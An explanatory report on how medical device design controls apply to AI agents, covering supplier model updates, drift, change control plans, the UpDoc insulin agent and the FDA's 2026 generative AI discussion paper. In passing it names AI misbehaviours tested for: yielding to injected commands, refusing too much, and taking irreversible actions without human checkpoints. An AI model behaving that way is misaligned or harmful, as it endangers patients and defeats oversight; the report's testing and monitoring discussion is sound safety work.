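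An agent's performance can also worsen when nobody has changed the agent. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (IMDRF, 2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes this as drift, in which the model stays the same while the population, the clinicians' habits or the incoming data move away from what it learned. The refund agent would drift if dishonest customers learned which stories get them a refund. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the current US regulation requires verification after release when the design changes, so drift alone would not trigger it. An agent's developer should therefore retest on fixed dates as well as after design changes.

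### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose a supplier announces that it will withdraw the refund agent's model in 90 days and offers a newer one. The developer first describes the change, including the two versions, their settings and anything else that comes with the new model. If the new model has web search on by default, the agent gains a tool that the hazard analysis didn't cover. The developer should keep everything else fixed for the first round of tests. If someone rewrites the prompt at the same time, a worse result could come from either the new model or the new prompt.

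The developer then assesses the impact by following the links in the traceability matrix. Any requirement that depends on the model's choices needs a new test.

| Requirement | What meets it | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| R1: $200 limit per order | Payment system | Result stands |
| R2: Added commands rarely lead to a request to pay | Prompt; records check | Test again, with a new search for wordings that work |
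| R3: No addresses from the shop's records | Lookup tool that omits them | Result stands |
| R4: No new refund until the last result is known | Lock in the payment system | Result stands |
| R5: Decisions match those of staff | Prompt; text of the policy | Test again |
| R6: Unreadable attachments go to staff | Check in the email reader | Test for the first time |
| R7: At most 15% of cases handed over | Prompt | Test again |

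The results for R1, R3 and R4 still apply if the new model reaches money and customer records through the same tools, because those tests never involved the model. The developer should confirm that the tools are the same. The R2 test needs new wordings as well as the old 40, since the new model might resist all 40 but follow a different one that the old model ignored. The R5 result could improve. The old model matched staff on 371 of 400 claims, and the new one must match them on at least 388 to pass.

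The matrix can't reveal an effect for which nobody wrote a requirement. The new model might apologise in words that admit legal liability. To look for such effects, the shop could run both models on two weeks of live emails, send only the old model's replies, and have an employee read the cases where the two differ.

A named person then approves or rejects the change against the original pass marks. If the new model fails on 7 pairs under R2 instead of 4, chance could easily explain the difference, but the agent still misses its pass mark. The developer can revise the prompt and test on fresh pairs, try another model or narrow the agent's use. The record should contain the new results, the reasons for keeping the old results and a way to reverse the change. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the only way to reverse the change may be to send every email to staff.

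### Software the maker cannot inspect

Device makers have long relied on other companies' software. IEC 62304 classifies software as "software of unknown provenance" if it is generally available and was not developed for the device. A bought database is a typical example. The category also includes older software that lacks adequate development records.

The standard allows such software if the maker identifies the exact version and plans how to handle updates. In safety classes B and C, the maker must also state what the device needs from the software, consider how an unexpected result could contribute to a hazard, and check the supplier's published list of known faults. The FDA likewise makes the device maker responsible for judging whether the supplier's development work was adequate and for deciding what else to do.

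A foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which an agent is built, fits the definition but makes the conditions harder to meet. A model rented over the internet may change while its name stays the same, so the developer may be unable to tell exactly which version is in use. A database supplier can publish a fault, such as losing a record when two users save at once, and fix it in the next version, but no list could contain every wording that makes a model follow a hidden command. The maker also has to state more requirements for a model than for a database. The shop needs a database only to store and return records, but it needs the model to judge claims, so the requirements for the model become most of the requirements for the product.

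*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) adds that the training data are too large to examine. It also lists the unknown effect of a new base model among the unsolved problems of testing and deployment. It is a perspective article with no experiment on model updates, but it accurately describes the refund agent's situation.

The IMDRF draft nonetheless tells makers who build on a foundation model to follow established practice for software of unknown provenance. It also tells them to consider the supplier's credibility, the model's origin and version history, how often it is updated and how long it will be supported. Where information is missing, the maker should work out how the gap could affect safety and add controls such as human oversight. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and it warns that generative and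 adaptive models may need more than it covers. But its advice agrees with the hazard analysis, which assumed that the model would fail and relied on the payment system to limit the loss.

### Four defences against a supplier's update

The FDA hasn't settled what it expects when a supplier changes a model. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency makes clear that the maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. The agency also asks which contracts and technical controls would help makers detect and respond to updates.

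The simplest defence is to fix the version. Many suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, and using one keeps the shop's test results valid for longer. The promise usually ends when the supplier retires the version. A fixed model also keeps its flaws, so if attackers discover a wording that works on it, the shop must go through the change procedure before it can use a corrected model. A developer that runs an openly available model on its own machines can keep it indefinitely, but must operate and secure it itself.

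A supplier agreement can require notice of changes, a description of each change and a period in which both versions are available. The notice period has to be longer than retesting takes. If retesting the refund agent takes six weeks and the shop gets two weeks' notice, it will be using an untested agent before it finishes. A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms. The FDA's paper suggests a voluntary alternative for medical devices, in which the model's developer files confidential information with the agency and device makers refer to it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the filing could include commitments to announce updates, and that the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Filing would not authorise the model for any use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, so the device maker would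 still have to prove that its own product is safe.

Repeated benchmark runs can catch a change that nobody announced. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough. Suppose the refund agent's developer reruns 100 of the R2 pairs each night and the true failure rate is 0.4%. At least one pair will fail on about one night in three, so staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm set at one failure. An alarm set at three failures would go off falsely about once in four months. If an unannounced update raises the true rate to 2%, that alarm has roughly a one in three chance of going off each night. The developer would then find out after about three nights on average, and the shop would be answering customers with the changed model in the meantime. A smaller deterioration would take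 much longer to detect.

The developer can also isolate the model behind ordinary code, which is why R1, R3 and R4 still held after the replacement. This defence doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty or on anyone noticing the update. It limits harm but doesn't preserve quality. If a new model refuses half of all valid claims, the payment system will still enforce the $200 limit, but the customers who made those claims will go unpaid.

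Isolation should come first because it works even when the others fail. A fixed version then lets the developer choose when to change, and the contract gives the developer time to test. The nightly runs mainly show when one of those arrangements has failed, and they help most if an alarm automatically sends new cases to staff.

### Changes authorised in advance

A maker that significantly changes a medical device normally has to ask the FDA for permission again. That rule suits a pump better than software that improves every month. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress provided for in December 2022, the FDA can authorise certain changes in advance. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* limits a plan to planned changes and requires the device to be safe and effective without any of them. A maker therefore can't sell an unfinished product by promising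 to fix it later. The refund agent fails R5, so its maker could not use such a plan to launch it now and wait for a better model.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, describes three parts. For the refund agent they might read:

- Description of modifications: The agent may move to a later version of the same supplier's model. Its tools, permissions and spending limits stay the same.
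- Modification protocol: The developer repeats the tests for R2, R5 and R7 on new emails with the original pass marks, then runs both models side by side for two weeks before switching.
- Impact assessment: A new model may judge claims better but obey commands that the old one ignored. The protocol includes a search for such commands, and the payment system limits the loss from any that the search misses.

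A plan works well for frequent changes if they are all of one kind. A single authorisation can cover many rounds of retraining, and the FDA guidance includes changes that software makes automatically. The maker still has to put each change through its quality system and should tell users about changes that affect how they use the device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to implement the changes "exactly as planned". If a maker releases a significant change that isn't in the plan, or skips part of the protocol, it probably needs a new submission, and departing from the plan can make the device legally adulterated. A maker can still decide not to make a planned change.

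A series of permitted changes could still add up to a worse product. Ong and colleagues worry that companies will present fine-tuning or a new document retrieval method as a low-risk revision of a device even when it changes the device's risks. Suppose each of twelve updates lowers the refund agent's agreement with staff by half a percentage point. Each drop is two claims in a test of 400, too few to distinguish from chance, but an agent that began at 99% would end at 93%. A fixed pass mark of 97% would stop the decline partway, whereas comparing each version only with the previous one would miss it.

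Supplier updates are harder to cover because a plan has to describe specific changes, and nobody can describe in detail a model that the supplier hasn't built. The refund agent's plan instead names a class of models and relies on the tests to reject bad ones. It's unclear whether the FDA would authorise a plan that broad. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a range of approaches to changes, from records in the maker's own quality system to prior FDA authorisation, with these plans as one possible mechanism.

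Timing is a greater obstacle. A protocol requires tests before release, but if a supplier replaces a model without changing its name, the new model reaches patients before the device maker has tested it. The maker has then departed from its plan, even though it made no change itself. A plan can cover a supplier's updates only if the maker controls when they take effect, either by fixing the version or by running its own copy of the model.

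## How the FDA has handled generative AI and a first agent-like device

Of the products the FDA is publicly known to have reviewed, UpDoc is the closest to an AI agent. It is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients talk or type to a conversational agent, which collects their readings and tells them their next dose. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December, 85 days later. The clearance included a predetermined change control plan, which describes the later changes the agency authorised in advance.

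### A conversational agent around a dose calculator

Before a patient starts, a clinician enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes two parts of the software behind the phone app. The Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, interacts with the patient. The Clinical Service presumably computes the doses, though the FDA states only that the cloud software does so from the clinician's parameters.

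Suppose a patient takes 20 units a night and tells the agent that her morning readings have been high all week. The agent records the readings, the dosing software applies the clinician's rule, and the agent tells her the new dose. Unless the clinician sets a different limit, one adjustment can't exceed 20%, so the new dose must be between 16 and 24 units. If she reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells her to seek medical attention. UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes these safeguards.

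The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The agent can't change the dose the calculator produces from those inputs, just as the refund agent can't make the payment system refund more than $200. But the agent can still give the calculator wrong inputs, which Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies as the highest remaining risk from the language model.

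For example, the patient might mention that she felt shaky last night but ate something and recovered. Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar. If the agent doesn't record it as a symptom, the lock never triggers, and the software may raise a dose that is already too high. The clinician's plan can allow an increase every three to ten days. Three consecutive wrong increases of 20% would raise a 20-unit dose to almost 35 units, unless the maximum dose stopped them first.

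### What evidence the FDA reports

The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older program that also calculates the next insulin dose but takes its data by keypad. The agency accepted that the two had the same intended use, which made UpDoc eligible for 510(k) clearance. Both are class II devices under a regulation originally meant for calculators that predict lung function.

Much of the evidence in the decision summary consists of records that design controls already require.

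| Evidence | What the FDA reports | What the published record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Requirements and design specifications linked to the intended use | The requirements themselves |
| Verification and validation | Comprehensive testing across the expected uses | How often the agent misrecorded what a patient told it |
| Risk analysis | Software hazards, their clinical effects and the measures against them | Which hazards UpDoc found |
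| Usability studies | Patients and clinicians could do all critical tasks safely | How many people took part |
| Cybersecurity | Measures suited to the device's connections and data | Whether anyone tried prompt injection |
| Clinical study | "Not applicable" | |

UpDoc's summary likewise states that the company did no clinical testing. Neither document names a language model or reports an evaluation of one. UpDoc may have given the FDA further test results in confidence, but the public record doesn't show other developers how to test such an agent or what error rate the FDA would accept.

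A Stanford trial published in 2023 tested a voice-based predecessor of the product and found that it got patients to their best insulin dose faster and improved their blood sugar, DHInsights reports. The trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc reportedly used when it launched in 2024. The result therefore supports the treatment method more than it supports whichever model the product now uses.

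It's disputed whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device. UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". A few months later, a spokesperson for the health department told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The agency may not count a device as generative if the language model only collects data for a conventional calculator. Or UpDoc may have been announcing a newer product than the one in the public record, as Innolitics suggested at the time. The announcement also describes the platform ordering follow-up tests, which is not among the uses the FDA cleared in December.

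### Which changes UpDoc may make

The FDA refers to six categories of permitted change in its decision summary but lists five, and UpDoc's summary also has five:

- default settings and definitions, such as the glucose target, the highest dose a clinician can set and which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar
- references to newly approved insulins
- dosing features such as carbohydrate counting
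- the interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
- other ways to enter the same data, such as a new glucose monitor or voice commands

Before releasing any of these changes, UpDoc must run automated tests of the software's parts, the connections between them and everything that worked before, and the software must pass all of them. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Experts also review the change, and UpDoc tests it with users if the risk warrants it.

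A 100% pass rule makes sense for code that gives the same dose every time, but the conversation needs a permitted failure rate and a calculated upper bound, as in the refund agent's rule on injected commands.

Replacing the language model isn't on the list, so if a supplier withdraws the model behind the agent, UpDoc has to judge whether the replacement could significantly affect safety and therefore needs a new submission. New languages are on the list as a change to the interface and to patients' instructions. If the agent will also converse in those languages, it will have to recognise symptom words such as "shaky" in Mandarin, for example, and this should be tested separately.

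### What other developers can take from the case

The clearance supports a design that earlier sections recommended for the refund agent, in which a developer can meet demanding controls by using the model for conversation but not for the dangerous decision. Innolitics advises other companies to take the same approach, converting free conversation into structured fields that are checked and confirmed before any fixed clinical logic uses them. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* adds that clinical AI will probably continue to support clinicians rather than make decisions itself, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine.

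The case provides no evidence that the controls work when the model itself makes the decisions. If UpDoc's agent chose the dose, the company could not have promised that the same inputs would always give the same answer, and most of its change plan would fail. The clearance also doesn't certify that UpDoc followed design controls. In its letter, the FDA reminds the company that those controls apply and that clearance doesn't mean the agency has found the device compliant with other legal requirements.

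### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices, which covers products that depend much more on the model. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether the law already allows the approaches it describes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came years after its 2021 action plan.

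The FDA believes a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, MedTech Dive reports. Doctors can't be tested on every possible case either, so they sit exams, work under supervision and go through periodic reassessment. The FDA is therefore considering a similar "competency-based" evaluation for devices, which would start with benchmarks, followed by confirmation in clinical settings and monitoring after sale.

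How much evidence a device needs would depend on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts:

1. It gives information that doesn't point to a particular action, such as a risk score for heart disease.
2. It directs someone towards an action.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The other scale rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, an agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking. The FDA would judge a conversation by where it realistically leads, because a chat that begins with general information can end in a recommendation.

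Lenz compares the two scales with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. They match most closely if one assumes, as device makers do, that the software will fail. Independence then affects the chance that a failure reaches the patient, because it determines whether anyone has an opportunity to catch it. But the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each position on the scales would require. Covington notes that it also hasn't explained how the scales relate to device classes I to III.

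### Ten things to benchmark

Benchmarking here means large-scale testing outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use the ones that fit its device and risks.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Late, missed and needless referrals; false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to prompt injection or emotional pressure; drifting in long conversations; refusing too much |
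| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or outdated |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, unusual patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
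| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Unclear or coercive language; users who trust the device too much |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Different results when testers repeat or reword a question |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Worse results for some accents, dialects or levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Plans that leave the safe limits; unnoticed tool errors; irreversible actions without a human checkpoint |

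Makers would set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, as clause 7.3 already requires. The FDA would require judges to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even when the judge is itself a language model. A language model used as a judge would also need checking against human verdicts, as the refund agent's judge did in the earlier example.

Benchmarks can't fully show how a device will perform in a clinic, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm their results. Makers can run the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside normal care, test it with trained actors playing patients, or have clinicians judge how it handles real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which follows patients from the time they start using the device. The FDA says it might not require one in every case.

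For questions with no single right answer, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of the median clinician. The two could lead to very different decisions, because a device that matches the median clinician might still make errors that a panel would have caught, and it would repeat them with every patient who uses it. The FDA asks commenters how large studies using either standard should be and hasn't proposed a number.

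### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after sale. The maker could periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software agents could do some of this monitoring.

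Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and a small company may run out of money paying for it. Monitoring covers the versions in use and the patients who use them, including failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to the companies that would benefit, but its argument about versions is sound. The refund agent needs retesting after each update for much the same reason.

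Monitoring, however, detects harm only after some has occurred. Suppose a device holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives a dangerous instruction in one of every 5,000. Clinicians review 1% of conversations and recognise every dangerous instruction they see. They would take 50 days on average to find the first one, and by then the device would have given about 100. A benchmark of 15,000 similar conversations would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault before anyone was hurt, and software can run that many quickly.

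So the trade makes more sense for clinical studies, which are slow and expensive, than for benchmarks. It also makes more sense when errors can be reversed. A device that sometimes explains a diet badly can be improved while in use, but one that starts stroke treatment needs strong evidence before it is used on any patient.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

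It is uncertain whether companies would do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the attention to it because she considers current standards too loose, and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. MedTech Dive also reported that, in a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, industry groups opposed universal requirements after sale while patients asked for stronger reporting. If the FDA lowered the evidence needed before sale and industry then weakened the monitoring, patients would have less protection at both stages. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has offered similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

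### The comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. Without such criteria, two companies could rate similar devices differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because a company might design its product to fall just below one instead of reducing the risk. It opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment gives a doctor time to catch an error, unlike one that recommends changing medication today.

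*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports responsible innovation. Doctors have an interest in avoiding liability, but their argument is also practical, since a doctor who receives a finished device can't rerun its tests or inspect its model.

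The disagreement over whether generative AI needs new rules predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The comparison with doctors has also led some lawyers to question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

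Lenz makes the most important objection for design controls, which is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A maker is supposed to derive its acceptance criteria from its requirements, and Lenz says the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk scales and tests.

### Examination or specification

Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She is right about much of the proposal, since makers would still begin with an intended use, test the finished product against preset criteria and then try it in realistic conditions. The list of ten elements would extend current practice by adding tests for prompt injection, drifting conversations and mishandled tools, which older software guidance did not need to cover.

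The proposal departs from design controls where it replaces the maker's own requirements with a shared exam. Innolitics welcomes the prospect of common benchmarks because reviewers could compare scores across products. But a shared exam covers only what its writers thought of, and an average score can hide failures on the hazard that matters most for a particular device. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern low blood sugar, a device that gets all 20 wrong can still score 98%. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into a model's training data.

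A maker could combine the two in the case of UpDoc's shaky patient, where the hazard is that the agent fails to record a symptom and the dose goes up. The maker might require the agent to record the symptom, or ask about it again, in at least 99.9% of conversations that mention one. It could then use the FDA's information-gathering element to design the test, and trace any failure to a specific hazard. In its comment, the Chamber, an industry lobby, similarly asks for tests of defined tasks under the intended use instead of a general claim of "competency". That request is closer to traditional design controls than the FDA's paper is.

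An examiner can measure how often an agent pauses for human approval before an irreversible action, but a designer can make the pause compulsory by having the tool refuse to act without an approval record. For such actions, this requirement gives stronger protection than any exam score, and the FDA should say so if it turns the paper into guidance. Exams are more useful for behavior that code can't enforce, such as noticing that a patient's story has changed. So far the FDA has only asked whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight, and has not proposed a separate framework for them.

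ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, has selected UpDoc for up to $9.2 million to build an autonomous heart failure agent intended for FDA authorisation, according to Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*. This agent may be a harder case for the FDA. If it chooses treatments itself instead of applying a clinician's fixed rule, UpDoc will have to show the FDA how good the model's decisions are.

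## What the controls have cost and prevented in medical devices

Makers of class II and III devices have had to follow design controls since the late 1990s, so there are nearly thirty years of recalls, injury reports and cost estimates to examine. These records are less informative than one would hope, because the FDA applied the rule to all these makers at once and companies' reporting of faults has changed since.

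### The recalls behind the rule

In January 1990 the FDA published a study of recalls from October 1983 to September 1989. It attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind the recalls to design faults, in products ranging from patient chair lifts to pacemakers. A second study, of software recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, attributed over 90% of software-related failures to design errors, usually because the company hadn't validated the software before routine production. The FDA cited both findings when it issued the design control rule in 1996.

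The 90% figure is less striking given that software doesn't wear out, so almost any software fault is a design fault. Wallace and Kuhn also report, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, that software accounted for only 165 of the 2,792 quality problems that led to recalls in those years, or 6%. None of the software recalls they examined, which ran to 1997, involved a death or serious injury.

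Estimates of the share of recalls due to design also varied. The FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule* gives 45 to 50% of all recalls between 1985 and 1989. The agency found 30% when it reviewed recalls from 1988 to 1991, and it used that lower figure to forecast what the rule would achieve.

### The 1996 forecast

Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA hired to estimate the rule's effects, put the cost to industry at $81.9 million a year on top of what companies already spent. Design controls accounted for $57.5 million of this, and other new duties, such as quality audits and supplier checks, accounted for the rest. Most of the design control cost was for testing, with $45.6 million for verification and validation, compared with $6.2 million for design reviews and $1.2 million for planning.

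The FDA expected the rule to prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries a year. The full cost comes to about $1.9 million to $2.3 million per death avoided, without counting the injuries prevented. GAO's *Medical Devices Current Good Manufacturing Practice Final Rule and Quality System Regulation* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the FDA valued each avoided death at $5 million. At that value, preventing the deaths alone was worth $180 million to $220 million a year, or 2.2 to 2.7 times the cost. ERG also expected 67 fewer recalls a year, which would save companies about $29 million.

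The paperwork came to an average of 487.5 hours for each of 7,237 manufacturers. About 198 of those hours were for setting up the new system, and 289 would recur every year. Design controls accounted for over 45% of the total.

### How ERG estimated the deaths avoided

ERG started with the deaths and serious injuries that companies and hospitals reported to the FDA in 1991 and narrowed them down in steps.

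| Step | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Reports involving class II and III devices | 1,030 | 16,185 |
| Due to device failure | 164 | 2,211 |
| Due to design, assuming 30% of device failures | 49 | 663 |
| Preventable, assuming 73% of design failures | 36 | 484 |
| Preventable, after allowing for unreported cases | 43 | 677 |

The 30% figure came from recalls, because the injury database had no code for design faults. But recalls and deaths may have different causes. A company may recall a product for a misprinted label that was unlikely to cause a death.

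The 73% came from a panel of engineers and regulatory specialists with long experience in device design. They examined a random sample of 100 design-related recalls and judged whether design controls could have prevented each one. The panel already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a fault look easier to foresee than it was. ERG's estimate also assumed strict compliance, so it did not account for companies that would follow the procedures badly.

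The FDA checked the result by another method. For three years of design-related recalls, it counted the deaths reported for the same devices from a year before each recall to three months after it. This gave about 60 deaths a year, and applying the panel's 73% to that gives 44. The check supports the number of deaths due to design, but it can't confirm the 73% because it reuses that figure.

The rule could have been worthwhile even if the panel was much too optimistic. If preventing a death is valued at $5 million, the rule would cover its cost by preventing 17 deaths a year. ERG estimated that design faults were killing 59 people a year, after allowing for unreported deaths. On that estimate, the controls would need to prevent 28% of those deaths.

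### Recalls since the rule took effect

ERG's assumptions can be tested against later data. Companies made an average of 359 recalls a year from 1988 to 1991, about 30% of them because of design. If the controls had prevented 73% of the design-related recalls and nothing else had changed, the annual total would have fallen below 300, and design would have caused about 10% of the remaining recalls.

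Recalls rose instead, from 604 in fiscal year 2003 to 1,190 in fiscal year 2012, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014). Class I recalls rose from 7 to 57 over the same period. Class I is the most serious of the three recall classes, the reverse of the FDA's numbering for devices. Faults in device or software design caused 36% of recalls from 2010 to 2012, more than the 26% caused by faulty materials and components, according to Becker's ASC's *Medical device recalls nearly double in 10 years*. The FDA estimated that addressing the most frequent causes might prevent as many as 400 recalls a year, which is more than the yearly total when ERG made its forecast.

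*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* attributes nearly 30% of the recalls it examined to design flaws, but over half of the Class I recalls, the most serious kind. It adds that the true share is probably higher, because the FDA's 27 categories of cause overlap and some design flaws are recorded under other categories.

Software has become a larger part of the problem, though researchers count it differently. Alemzadeh (2013) includes every failure of a computer-based device, even a failed battery, and cites an earlier study of recalls of devices that use software. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* gives a separate count of recalls for software problems.

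| Period | Recalls examined | What the researchers counted | Number and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1983–1991 | 2,792 quality problems behind recalls | Software faults | 165 (6%) |
| 1999–2005 | About 3,800 | Recalls of devices that use software | 1,261 (33.4%) |
| 2006–2011 | 5,294 | Failures of software, hardware, input/output or batteries in computer-based devices | 1,210 (22.9%) |
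| January 2009–May 2011 | 1,845 | Software problems | 279 (15.1%) |

The last two rows agree better than they seem to. According to *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, a review of such studies, software faults accounted for 64% of Alemzadeh's 1,210 recalls. Those software recalls were about 15% of all recalls in the period, compared with 6% in the 1980s.

### Infusion pumps, 2005 to 2009

An infusion pump delivers a drug or nutrient to a patient at a set rate. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) reports about 56,000 adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009, and 87 recalls, including 14 Class I recalls. The FDA announced at the time that the reports included more than 500 deaths. A report doesn't establish that the pump was at fault. In the 1991 data, ERG attributed only about one in six reported deaths to device failure.

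Many of the faults were the kind design controls are meant to catch. One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, which could turn a rate of 10 into 100. Some screens didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Other pumps failed to sound an alarm, broke in routine use or caught fire.

The FDA found these problems across manufacturers, pump types and places of use, and concluded that many came from poor design and engineering. It had been enforcing design controls for more than six years when the period began. Some pumps in use were probably older designs, but that is unlikely to explain such a widespread pattern.

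The FDA admitted that dealing with each fault as it arose had not been adequate. It proposed that makers of new or modified pumps submit detailed design information before clearance and explain how they had reduced the risks at each stage. They would also validate each pump where people would use it, such as in a hospital ward or a home. The FDA warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing its pump, and offered to check the pump's code for errors. It also worked with outside researchers on a free software safety model that any manufacturer could adapt.

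These measures moved part of the design evidence from the company's files, which an inspector might read years later, to the application, which a reviewer reads before the pump goes on sale. That was a sensible response to controls that companies had been carrying out poorly or not at all.

The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* states that the agency successfully carried out the planned actions, but carrying them out does not show that fewer patients were harmed. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* lists 45 hardware failures and 17 software failures among 72 direct causes, and the FDA most often found device design to be the underlying cause. Both classifications can be right, since a pump casing that cracks in normal use is a hardware failure that a designer could have prevented.

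### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Several recent studies examine recalls of medical devices that use AI, most of which analyse images or heart signals. The studies draw on overlapping FDA lists, so their samples are not independent. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) studied the causes of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict a recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also describes what went wrong with devices.

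| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | — | 162 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | — |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |

Software problems led to 85 of the 113 recalls in the last study. Examples include wrong drug doses, and scans that a system lost or sent to several patients.

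Chen and colleagues found that software design caused 68 of the 162 AI device recalls they studied and device design caused another 13, or 50% in total. The same two causes accounted for 22% of the 43,100 recalls of all devices with 510(k) clearance. The difference is probably due more to software in general than to AI, because these causes accounted for 47% of recalls across all software-related devices. Companies were still investigating 23% of the AI recalls, so the shares could change.

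Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices as a whole. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. The gap may also arise because large companies sell more units and so hear about more faults, or because they are better at reporting them.

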